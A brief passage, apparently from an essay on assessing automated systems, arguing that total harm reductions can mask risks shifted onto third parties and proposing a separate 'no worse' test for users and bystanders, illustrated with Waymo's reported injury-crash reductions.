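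Some people would accept this because it means 40 fewer harms a year. But the child who gets the adult dose of paracetamol had no say and gains nothing from the shorter wait. The bookkeeper's clients are in a similar position if her agent saves her an hour a day and she doesn't lower her fees. She could compensate them, pay for better backups or ask for their consent, but she wouldn't think of any of these if she looked only at the total.

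An assessor can detect such transfers by applying the "no worse" test to users and third parties separately. According to Waymo's figures, its cars pass the test for the groups outside the car that it reports on, with injury crashes down 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.
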